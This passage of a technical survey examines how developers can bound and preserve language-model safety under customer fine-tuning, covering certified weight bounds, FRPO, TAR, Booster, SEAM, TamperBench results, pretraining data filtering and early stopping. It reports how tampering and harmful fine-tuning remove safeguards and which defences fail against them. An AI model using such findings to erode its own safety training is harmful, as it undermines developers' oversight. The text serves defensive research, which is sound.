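A rough calculation shows how fast this happens. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, random weights that keep the activations at a steady size have an average magnitude of about 0.0125. If every input is uncertain by 0.001, the interval method multiplies that uncertainty by the sum of the weights' magnitudes, about 51. Ignoring activation functions, the uncertainty grows to 0.05 after one layer, 2.6 after two and 133 after three. If the activations are around 1, the bound is useless by the second layer.

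Early weights have the most layers after them, so their limits must be extremely narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that early layers can become effectively frozen in deep networks, while the last layers keep some freedom. For a language model with dozens of layers, a certified box might allow little more than retraining the last layers. Text generation adds another difficulty because the model reads each token it has written before it chooses the next one. Once two models in the box could choose different tokens, the calculation must follow both continuations.

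### What a finite sample adds

A certificate for a set of test examples isn't yet a guarantee for new ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall below the true average. For errors between 0 and 1, $N$ examples and confidence $1-\beta$, the correction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With 3,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is $\sqrt{\ln 20 / 6000} \approx 0.022$, or 2.2 percentage points. Even if the certificate ruled out failure on all 3,000 prompts, the harm bound would be 2.2%, more than twenty times the 0.1% bound for a single tested model with no failures on the same prompts. Reducing the correction to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million examples.

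Hoeffding's inequality needs so many prompts because it allows for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where samples vary most. The developer can avoid this problem, though not the looseness of the intervals, by applying the calculation for a clean test to the whole box. If the intervals rule out a harmful response from every model in the box on all 3,000 prompts, then with 95% confidence they would fail to do so on less than 0.1% of similar prompts. No model in the box can have a higher harm rate than that. The developer must fix the box before drawing these prompts, because a box usually looks better on the examples used to search for it.

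### A bound based on distance

A developer could skip the intervals and assume a limit on how fast the harm rate changes as the weights move. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, derived a bound of this kind for a method that makes a reasoning model safer. The method creates 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores their responses and moves the weights towards the better copies. Each update also pulls the weights back towards their starting point $\theta_0$:

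$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, g_t - \eta c\,(\theta_t - \theta_0).$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction suggested by the scores, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the strength of the pull. Suppose that $g_t$ is never longer than $\Gamma$ and that $\eta c$ is at most 1. Then the weights can never be further than $\Gamma/c$ from where they started. If the harm rate also changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

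$$|p - p_0| \le \frac{L\,\Gamma}{c},$$

where $p_0$ and $p$ are the harm rates before and after training.

Latif and colleagues state that they estimated neither $L$ nor $\Gamma$. They could have recorded the length of each $g_t$ during training, but $L$ is much harder to find. Comparing two models gives only a lower limit on $L$, which is the observed change divided by the distance between the models. An upper limit has to hold for every model in the region, and interval bound propagation is meant to provide such a limit.

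For small changes, the divergence from the reference model is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}v^\top F v$, where $v$ is the change in the weights and $F$ describes how sensitive the model's responses are to each combination of weights. Two changes of equal length can therefore affect behaviour very differently. The constant $L$ has to hold even for the change that affects behaviour most, so it could be very large.

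The pull is also fairly weak in Latif and colleagues' setting. They tested the model after 150 updates, when the pull reduced the greatest possible distance by 30%, from $0.075\,\Gamma$ to $0.053\,\Gamma$. It was much more effective in practice than that reduction would imply. On 200 harmful prompts with eight responses each, VibeThinker-3B's harm rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9% with the pull and to 13.8% without it. Accuracy on 200 maths problems was 92.5% with the pull, half a point below the original.

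Each result comes from a single training run, and the team had used the same test prompts in earlier exploratory runs. The training was itself meant to reduce harm, so the experiment doesn't test whether the pull would preserve safety while a customer trains the model for another purpose.

### Anchoring a safety circuit

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) leaves the weights free and limits changes in a small set of internal features. The paper studies models that improve by training on problems they generate themselves. To find the features, Liu, Fu and Ho used transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given prompt. They estimated how much each feature raised the probability of refusing harmful prompts. The features above a threshold, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total,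 formed the safety circuit $S$, and a penalty during training discouraged changes in them.

Their theorem says that if this penalty is at most $\varepsilon$, the average probability of refusal changes by at most

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad C = \frac{L_g\,B\,\sqrt{|S|}}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in the circuit, $B$ is their largest possible value and $L_g$ is the rate at which the probability of refusal responds to them. Liu and colleagues give no values for these constants. If the circuit had 10,000 features and both other constants were 1, $C$ would be about 71. Limiting the change in refusals to one percentage point would then require a penalty below 0.00000002.

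The proof also treats the probability of refusal as a function of the circuit alone. Liu and colleagues say that this is an empirical property and not a premise of the theorem, but the proof uses it, and their experiment contradicts it. They set the circuit's features to zero in a Llama model and gave it 520 harmful requests that they hadn't used to find the circuit. The refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, whereas altering the same number of random features had no consistent effect. So the circuit has a large effect on refusal, but the model still refused about half the requests without it. Fine-tuning could change whatever produces those refusals without changing the circuit.

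The proof also has a gap, because it limits the change on each prompt by comparing the overall distribution of activations before and after training. If two prompts exchanged their activations, the distribution would stay the same, but the model's response to both could change. One version of the method described in the paper penalises the squared change in each feature on each prompt, which would close this gap. The prompts used for the penalty would also have to resemble the harmful prompts that the theorem covers.

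The training results are much better than the theory. After 500 steps of self-training without the circuit penalty, the refusal rate of Qwen3-4B fell from 99% to 70%, and those of two smaller models dropped similarly. With the penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95%. After 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B still refused 95.8% of harmful requests with the penalty, compared with 61.2% without it. The penalty lowered its average score on the capability tests by only half a point.

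However, the paper is inconsistent about how strong the penalty was. Liu and colleagues give the weight as 0.1 for the main experiments but later recommend 0.8, and when they tested different weights, the refusal rate was only about 90% at 0.5. This matters because heavier penalties also made the model refuse more harmless requests. At 0.8, they report only that these refusals stayed below 18%.

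## Training the model beforehand to resist later changes

Limits on outputs and weights apply during fine-tuning, so they have no effect if the person running the training leaves them out. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore argue that the developer should harden the model before anyone else trains it. Hardening changes the model the customer starts with, in the hope that the same data and training program will then do less damage.

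Hardening also changes the weights, so the developer has to finish it before the safety evaluation. The hardened model is then the reference model.

### FRPO: training against the worst nearby model

Ordinary reinforcement learning for safety rewards safe responses and maximises the average reward. Two models can earn the same average and still differ greatly in how much of it they lose when somebody fine-tunes them. Sabbaghi and colleagues' method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), instead maximises the lowest average reward that any derivative within a divergence budget $B$ could have. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the model in training, the objective is

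$$\max_{\pi_0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\big] \le B.$$

A separate KL penalty keeps $\pi_0$ close to the model it was before hardening.

Searching through every possible derivative would be hopeless, but the worst one has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number $\lambda$ depends on the budget, and a larger budget means a smaller $\lambda$. The program can therefore work out the worst case from the model's own responses, without fine-tuning anything. The lowest average reward is

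$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\Big\{-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big] - \lambda B\Big\}.$$

Suppose one model earns a reward of 0.9 for every response, while another earns 1 for 90% of its responses and 0 for the other 10%. Both average 0.9. No derivative of the first model within any finite budget can have a lower average reward, because the first model never gives a response that earns less than 0.9. For the second model, setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 makes each failure 148 times more probable relative to each success. Failures then make up 94% of responses, and the average reward falls to 0.06. This change uses about 2 nats of the budget per response.

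FRPO fixes $\lambda$ in advance and maximises the first term of the formula, which gives these two models scores of 0.9 and 0.45. A lower $\lambda$ penalises low-reward responses more heavily. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the score becomes the plain average, and FRPO turns into GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

GRPO and FRPO differ in how heavily they penalize rare failures. Both have the model write several responses to a prompt and compare each reward with the group's average. Suppose there are eight responses, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. GRPO penalizes a failed response 1.75 times as heavily when it is the only failure as when half the group fails. For FRPO with a $\lambda$ of 0.2, the same ratio is almost seven. Later training could make rare failures common, so it makes sense to keep reducing them even after the average reward is high.

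If the reward is 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one, the worst case for a single prompt is the same as in the earlier inequality between KL divergence and harm. FRPO can therefore tighten a KL-based harm bound only by lowering the harm rate the developer measures before release. Any further benefit has to appear under ordinary fine-tuning, which may leave a hardened model less harmful than the worst-case derivative.

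The budget is also an average over prompts. Half the prompts in Sabbaghi and colleagues' safety training were harmless, so a derivative model that used none of the budget on those could use twice the average on the harmful half.

### Setting the strength of the penalty

To choose $\lambda$, Sabbaghi and colleagues approximate the worst-case reward for small budgets. If the rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the approximation and the value of $\lambda$ that achieves it are

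$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2B}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2B}}.$$

The more the rewards vary, the more reward a derivative model can lose by giving the worse responses more often. The standard deviation of the rewards settled at about 0.07 in safety training. Sabbaghi and colleagues set the budget to the range they had measured in ordinary fine-tuning, 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, for which the rule gives a $\lambda$ from 0.35 down to 0.09. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 5, and 0.2 preserved safety best or close to best in both of their models.

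However, the theory's budget covers a whole response, while the range they put into the rule is per token. At these rates, a 100-token response diverges by roughly 2 to 30 nats, for which the rule would give a $\lambda$ of 0.035 to 0.009, lower than any value they tried. The approximation is also unreliable for budgets that large.

The training program makes a similar switch. In theory, the change in a response's probability is the product of the changes for all its tokens, but the program averages over the tokens instead. This may be why a per-token budget gives a useful $\lambda$ in practice. The good results support 0.2 as a setting, but they don't show that the hardened model has a high reward everywhere within 2 to 30 nats.

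### How FRPO performed

Sabbaghi and colleagues hardened Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation service and the StrongREJECT judge scored responses to the harmful prompts. A helpfulness model scored responses to the harmless ones, so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything. For comparison, the team trained copies of the same two models with GRPO on the same data and let them move about equally far from their starting points. Both methods produced similar safety scores before any later fine-tuning.

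The models trained with FRPO kept more of their safety after fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions, they refused more HarmBench requests than any other model in the comparison, including a Llama model with Meta's own safety training. When fine-tuned on GSM8K maths problems, they did better than the GRPO models, although Mistral's safety still fell considerably. A Llama model trained to respond incoherently to harmful requests did better on this task than both the FRPO and GRPO models.

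Customers who fine-tune a hardened model seem to lose little performance. After the maths fine-tuning, the FRPO version of Mistral solved 56.2% of the problems, the GRPO version 55.5%, and the original 57.4%. The two hardened versions also scored almost the same on general knowledge and coding.

The models were less able to withstand reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness on 15,000 prompts. They all became less safe as their responses grew longer and more detailed. A lower $\lambda$ preserved more safety but made the models slightly less helpful.

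The broadest test used the same 48 Mistral fine-tuning setups that showed how far ordinary training moves a model. These varied in method (full training or LoRA), learning rate, number of epochs (one or two) and dataset (Alpaca or GSM8K). FRPO preserved more safety than GRPO across this range. When fine-tuning moved the model more than 0.3 nats per token, its helpfulness score collapsed. Sabbaghi and colleagues take this as a natural limit on useful fine-tuning, since going further ruins the model. That may be true for a chatbot, but a customer who wants a model only to sort complaints doesn't need helpful conversation and could go further without noticing the damage.

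FRPO isn't specific to safety, so the team also tested whether it could preserve a skill. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths with a reward for correct final answers, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples. They measured maths accuracy with MATH500 and coding with MBPP+.

| Maths training | MATH500 before coding | MATH500 after coding | MBPP+ after coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
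| FRPO, $\lambda = 10$ | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 4$ | 73.2% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 2$ | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 73.0% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 73.4% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 73.4% | 59.3% | 61.7% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

This is the clearest result in the paper. With the best setting, the model kept 22 points more maths accuracy than with GRPO and learned to code equally well. The rewards varied more here, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the rule for $\lambda$ gives values between 0.65 and 2.5. The two best settings are inside that range.

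Accuracy in the table is also somewhat noisy, dipping at 0.5 and recovering at 0.2, and even the best model lost 8.5 points. The coding stage used LoRA because full fine-tuning had reduced maths accuracy too much, so hardening did not remove the need for a limit during fine-tuning.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also compared FRPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, an older technique that trains a model to keep its performance when its weights change slightly in any direction. Sharpness-aware minimisation preserved more safety than GRPO alone but less than FRPO. Many of these slight changes barely affect the model's responses, so protecting against all of them may waste effort.

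### Simulating harmful fine-tuning

FRPO considers every derivative within a budget, however it came about. Other hardening methods imitate the harmful training that they are meant to resist.

TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, runs short simulated fine-tuning sessions during safety training. Let $\Delta\theta_{\text{sim}}$ be the change that a simulated session makes to the weights $\theta$. TAR lowers

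$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \gamma\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \Delta\theta_{\text{sim}}).$$

The first term preserves ordinary abilities, and the second measures how unsafe the altered copy is. The program discards the copy and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated session does less damage. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the resulting model against fine-tuning runs of up to 5,000 steps.

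TAR's simulations take a lot of compute and can also damage the model. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned a public TAR model on Alpaca, it fitted the data less well than the other models. On GSM8K, its harmfulness score fell, but only because the model no longer gave useful answers: its helpfulness had dropped to about 0.1.

Booster (2025) uses a cheaper simulation of a single step. Let $h(\theta)$ be the loss on harmful examples, which is low when the model finds them easy to produce, and let $g$ be the direction in which $h$ rises fastest, with length 1. Booster adds a multiple of

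$$h(\theta) - h(\theta - s\,g)$$

to the ordinary safety-training loss. This is the progress that one step of size $s$ on harmful data would make. A model with a small value should learn harmful responses slowly, at least at first.

At each step of safety training, Vaccine (2024) finds the small disturbance to the model's internal activations that would most weaken its safe responses, adds that disturbance, and trains the model to respond safely anyway. This is meant to keep the model's responses safe when later fine-tuning disturbs its activations. The method doesn't simulate training on harmful data.

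The original tests of Vaccine and Booster used small fine-tuning datasets in which up to a fifth of the examples were harmful. Neither method kept the harm rate near its starting level in Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison, where half the examples were harmful.

SEAM (2025) takes a different approach and makes harmful training ruin the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_u$ the gradient of the loss on useful ones. After a small step of size $\eta$ on harmful data, the loss on useful tasks is approximately

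$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_h \cdot g_u.$$

SEAM trains the model until these gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so that learning harmful responses makes the model worse at other tasks. In SEAM's own tests, models stayed safe after light harmful fine-tuning and lost their general abilities when it was heavy.

This would deter someone who wants a capable and harmful model. It helps the school chatbot's maker less, because the lesson material is harmless and training on it may weaken refusals without following the harmful gradient. A customer whose data accidentally contains some harmful text could also end up with a broken model and not know why.

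### Testing hardened models with many fine-tuning runs

A defence can pass the tests in its own paper because the authors chose a learning rate or dataset that suits it. Other teams have since found some published defences weaker than first reported. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for comparing defences more fairly. It covers 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

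Hossain and colleagues subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberately trying to remove its safeguards. A search program tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method. They reported the most harmful result among the runs that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, a model that agrees to every request could count as dangerous even if tampering had left it unable to give useful answers.

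The StrongREJECT judge scored each response from 0 to 1, with higher scores for responses that complied more fully and gave more specific and convincing help. The score rises with the rate of harmful responses but isn't itself a rate. Each of the 21 models reached at least 0.74 under its most damaging treatment. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were no more resistant.

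The hardened Llama models resisted tampering little better than the original. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any tampering was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, which changes how the model represents harmful requests internally, helped somewhat against fine-tuning on harmless data, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the original. It made almost no difference against deliberate tampering.

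Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods to three models themselves, using the settings from the original papers. With Booster, the average under deliberate tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Booster and TAR did better against light fine-tuning, which is closer to what their designers intended. Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful, and they tuned the settings of both defences. Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Without the restrictions on fine-tuning, every score was again at least 0.82. Hardening may therefore be useful against accidental contamination of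 a customer's data, even where it fails against a determined attacker.

All of these experiments test a model only against the runs that somebody tried. One bad run is enough to prove that a model fails, but even if it passes 40 trials, a 41st might produce a higher score than any of them.

A developer could estimate how often a hardened model's safety survives fine-tuning by ordinary customers. Suppose the developer draws 48 jobs at random from those that customers submit, runs them on the hardened model, and finds that every resulting model stays below an agreed harm rate. The calculation used for a clean safety test then gives 95% confidence that fewer than 6.1% of such jobs would exceed the rate. Sabbaghi and colleagues' 48 settings don't support this claim, because the researchers chose them from a grid with only two datasets. Even a random sample of customer jobs wouldn't measure the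 risk from an attacker, who looks for the jobs that exceed the rate.

No limit on the harm rate can hold for every possible fine-tuning run, because someone who has the model's weights can overwrite all of them. A useful guarantee would have to cover a limited set of runs, such as those of up to 1,000 training steps, and prove that none of them raises the harm rate above a certain level. None of these hardening methods has such a proof.

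### Lacking a capability and refusing to use it

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse requests that it could fulfil. The knowledge remains in the weights, so later training only has to get the model to use it. A model that never learned that knowledge would have to learn it first, which takes suitable data and more training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering the text on which a model first learns language to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons. They measured the model's knowledge of this biology with a public set of exam-style questions about related but fairly harmless facts. A program searched every document for a list of suspect terms. The stricter version discarded every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents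 in the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still did much worse on the questions than the unfiltered one. Earlier defences applied after initial training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filter had no noticeable effect on tests of other subjects.

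Harmless fine-tuning is the more relevant test for most customers. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. An unfiltered model they had protected with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly recovered its knowledge. This makes sense, because circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the model. Wikipedia articles on other subjects can't easily teach a filtered model facts it never had.

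Whether someone can deliberately train away a model's resistance depends on their compute and data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more. Good data may be harder to get than compute. The datasets and questions for their benchmark and its companions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably need rarer expertise. They also say their tests give only a lower limit on the worst possible result.

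Filtering a model's training data has limits as a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, so a model that can search the web may find and use what its developer removed. Adding circuit breaking helped when the prompt contained the answer, but no combination of defences in the study withstood every test.

Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge, not for general behaviour. Other teams had trained models on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and O'Brien and colleagues found that these models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that a model can learn to insult someone or agree to a harmful request from almost any data, because neither requires precise knowledge. A developer can filter out instructions for a particular weapon, but not everything that a model could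 use to deceive or discriminate.

Depending on the judge, a harm bound may not reflect this difference. If fine-tuning leads a filtered model to answer a dangerous question, the reply may be confident but useless. A judge that looks for compliance would still count it as harmful, so the measured harm rate would rise even though the reply gave no real help. For the few subjects where accurate instructions are the main danger, the developer would need a separate test of the model's knowledge.

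### Passing safety pretraining on to other models

Developers can add safe examples to the initial training data as well as removing dangerous ones. The makers of SafeLM-1.7B rewrote moderately unsafe web pages with safer wording and context, and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2-1.7B, its counterpart with ordinary initial training. Both models then had the same safety training. One epoch of fine-tuning on GSM8K raised SafeLM's average harm rate on four benchmarks from 0.16% to 0.80%, and SmolLM2's from 2.58% to 14.16%.

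SafeLM can do very little. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, a four-option test where guessing earns 25%, and solved 5% of the maths problems. Its harm rate may be low partly because it can't write a useful harmful response. Repeating such training for every model would also be very expensive.

Shang and colleagues therefore tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to more capable models, called students. The student writes a response to a safety prompt. SafeLM computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in that response, and training reduces the student's KL divergence from SafeLM. The student also trains on ordinary instructions to keep its abilities. If its tokenizer differs from SafeLM's, the method first aligns the spans of text that their tokens cover.

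The table gives average harm rates before and after the maths fine-tuning, and average accuracy on four tests of ability before it.

| Model | Safety method | Harm rate before | Harm rate after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B | Safety pretraining | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Transfer from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
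| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary safety training | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Transfer from SafeLM | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary safety training | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Transfer from SafeLM | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.5% |

The transfer reduced the damage in all three students without lowering their average ability much, and it worked best in the student most similar to SafeLM. The benefit depended on the student writing the responses itself. When SmolLM2 learned from text that SafeLM had written, its harm rate rose from 0.31% before fine-tuning to 15.47% after, presumably because it had never practised recovering from its own mistakes. The two versions of SmolLM2 looked almost equally safe before fine-tuning, so a developer couldn't have predicted which would stay safe by evaluating the reference model.

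None of the students would suit a developer who needs a harm rate below 1%. Even the best one became about 32 times as harmful after one epoch of training on harmless maths data. The advantage also shrank when Shang and colleagues replaced some of the maths data with harmful examples. On a different benchmark, the SmolLM2 student's harm rate was 51.0% with 10% harmful data, compared with 57.4% after ordinary safety training. With 20% harmful data, the two no longer clearly differed. SafeLM itself stayed at 23.2%, which means much of its resistance had not transferred to the student.

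Shang and colleagues repeated the transfer with a filtered model from the *Deep Ignorance* study as the teacher. The student, Zephyr-7B, had ordinary initial training and so had already learned some of the biology. It answered 31.3% of the questions correctly after the transfer, and 32.0% after fine-tuning on maths. With a standard method for removing knowledge from a trained model, the score started lower, at 28.1%, but rose to 36.3% after the same fine-tuning. The transfer suppressed the student's knowledge rather than removing it, but the knowledge stayed suppressed after fine-tuning. Maths problems contain no biology, so this test is much easier than the one the teacher's developers ran, which used 305 million tokens of relevant text.

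## Testing the fine-tuned model against the original bound

Hardening, output penalties and weight limits can reduce the damage from fine-tuning, but none yet gives a tight bound on the harm from an ordinary fine-tuned language model. The developer therefore has to test the fine-tuned model itself. Checks on the customer's data and during training can't replace that test, but they take fewer resources and let the developer stop a bad run early.

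### Scoring the data before training

A moderation filter can remove openly harmful examples, but it does little against data that looks innocent and still damages safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples that a content audit had classed as benign. Before the training, nearly all responses to harmful requests scored 1 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, but many scored between 2 and 5 afterwards.

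Wang and colleagues, who tracked how Qwen3-8B's weights drifted in a "danger direction", use the same idea to score single training examples. They train one copy of the model on harmful data and another on safety data. The resulting weight changes, scaled to length 1, give a danger direction $\hat V_{\text{danger}}$ and a safety direction $\hat V_{\text{safety}}$. For each example $z$, they then compute the update $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step on $z$ would make to each weight matrix $m$:

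$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle.$$

The angle brackets measure how far the update points along a direction, so a high score means the example pulls the model towards the harmful copy and away from the safe one. Without division by the length of the update, examples with short responses got high scores even when they did little damage.

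To test the scores, the team took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the least risky, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. The table gives the harm rates after fine-tuning. The first three rows use Dolly, and the last two use scores computed on a different model from the one trained.

| Model trained | Model used for scoring | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Least risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
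| Qwen3-8B | Same | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Same | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | 28.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

The harm rate fell steadily from group to group in 10 of the 12 main comparisons. With a reward model that rated how safe each example looked, it fell steadily in one of six.

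The scores rank examples but don't predict a harm rate. Training ran for ten epochs at a learning rate the team chose to cause strong damage, and a gentler run would presumably cause less. In the last row, training on even the least risky group left the model with a harm rate of 28%. The team also didn't test removing the riskiest fifth and training on the rest, which is the obvious use of the scores. For now, the scores are best for deciding which datasets need a human reviewer or closer monitoring.

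### When to stop training

During training, the program can pause every few dozen steps, have the model answer the safety prompts, and measure its divergence from the reference model. These prompts must resemble the ones the harm bound covers. Latif and colleagues point out that the small divergences they logged during training don't bound the harm rate in plain chat, because they measured them in a different context.

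A stopping rule should depend on the total divergence so far, not on how fast it is growing. In the run that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, safety collapsed after the drift had slowed. The timing also differed between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost safety fairly evenly when they trained it on Alpaca, so a threshold that suits one model may be wrong for another.

Ordinary fine-tuning quickly exceeds any divergence budget small enough to give a tight bound, so the judge should also score the responses at each pause. Suppose the developer uses 300 safety prompts and pauses fine-tuning eight times. Stopping at the first harmful response would be too strict, because a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% gives at least one in 26% of such checks. If the developer stops only when a check finds at least three harmful responses, that model has less than a 3% chance of triggering a stop across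 all eight pauses. A model whose harm rate has reached 2% has a 94% chance of triggering a stop at a single pause.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, stopping fine-tuning early avoided most emergent misalignment and kept most of the task learning. But the right stopping point varied even for the same model and data. The last safe checkpoint of Qwen3-235B came at step 24 with one random seed and at step 12 with another, so a developer can't reuse the stopping point from an earlier run. Stopping early may also leave a hidden weakness, because the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts.

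The researchers had no access to intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

When developers choose the copy with the best safety score from several, that score overstates how safe the copy is, because part of its advantage over the others is luck. The final test therefore needs prompts that were not used for training, monitoring or choosing the copy.

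### Running the same test again

The retest should use the same prompt selection method, judge, system prompt and decoding settings as the original evaluation. Otherwise a change in the score could come from the test rather than the fine-tuning. Decoding settings control how the model picks each token. For example, at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make its choices more random.

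Fraser and colleagues measured how much apparently minor choices matter by testing 150 fine-tuned copies of their Llama and Mistral models, covering up to five epochs and five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the Llama model's harm rate after four epochs on Dolly was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. When the team tested the same weights five times at 0.7, the scores usually varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

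A larger study from the same institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether safety rises or falls can also depend on the test. The researchers fine-tuned four models on five datasets with four LoRA settings and tested them on 1,840 prompts from several benchmarks. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of prompts from BeaverTails. For the smallest Llama model, harm often fell between the first and fifth epochs according to one judge, while compliance rose according to another. Safety also tended to recover in later epochs, whereas Fraser and colleagues had found that harm stayed level or increased.

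Using the same judge for both models doesn't help if it can't assess the derivative's responses correctly. Qwen-3-4B, fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions, answered many safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, and the measured harm rate rose from 27% to 49%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a separate language model, to identify incoherent answers. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the customer's task, because a model that refuses an open-ended request may comply when the same request is written as a multiple-choice question.

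Some developers already test derivatives. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini in 2025, OpenAI checked the model against its usage policies for 13 minutes before making it available, according to its log. On SORRY-Bench, the derivatives were less harmful on average than the original, but one wrote a death threat, which the team never saw the original do. A customer who repeats such a test may be flagged under the same policies. OpenAI flagged the team's account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the benchmark's prompts, and the team had to drop ten of those prompts.

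### How often to repeat the test and the training

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging prompts as safe or unsafe from a single response misclassifies 7.6% of them, and recommends at least three responses per prompt. This is useful for identifying dangerous prompts, but a fixed number of responses gives a better estimate of the average harm rate when each one answers a different prompt.

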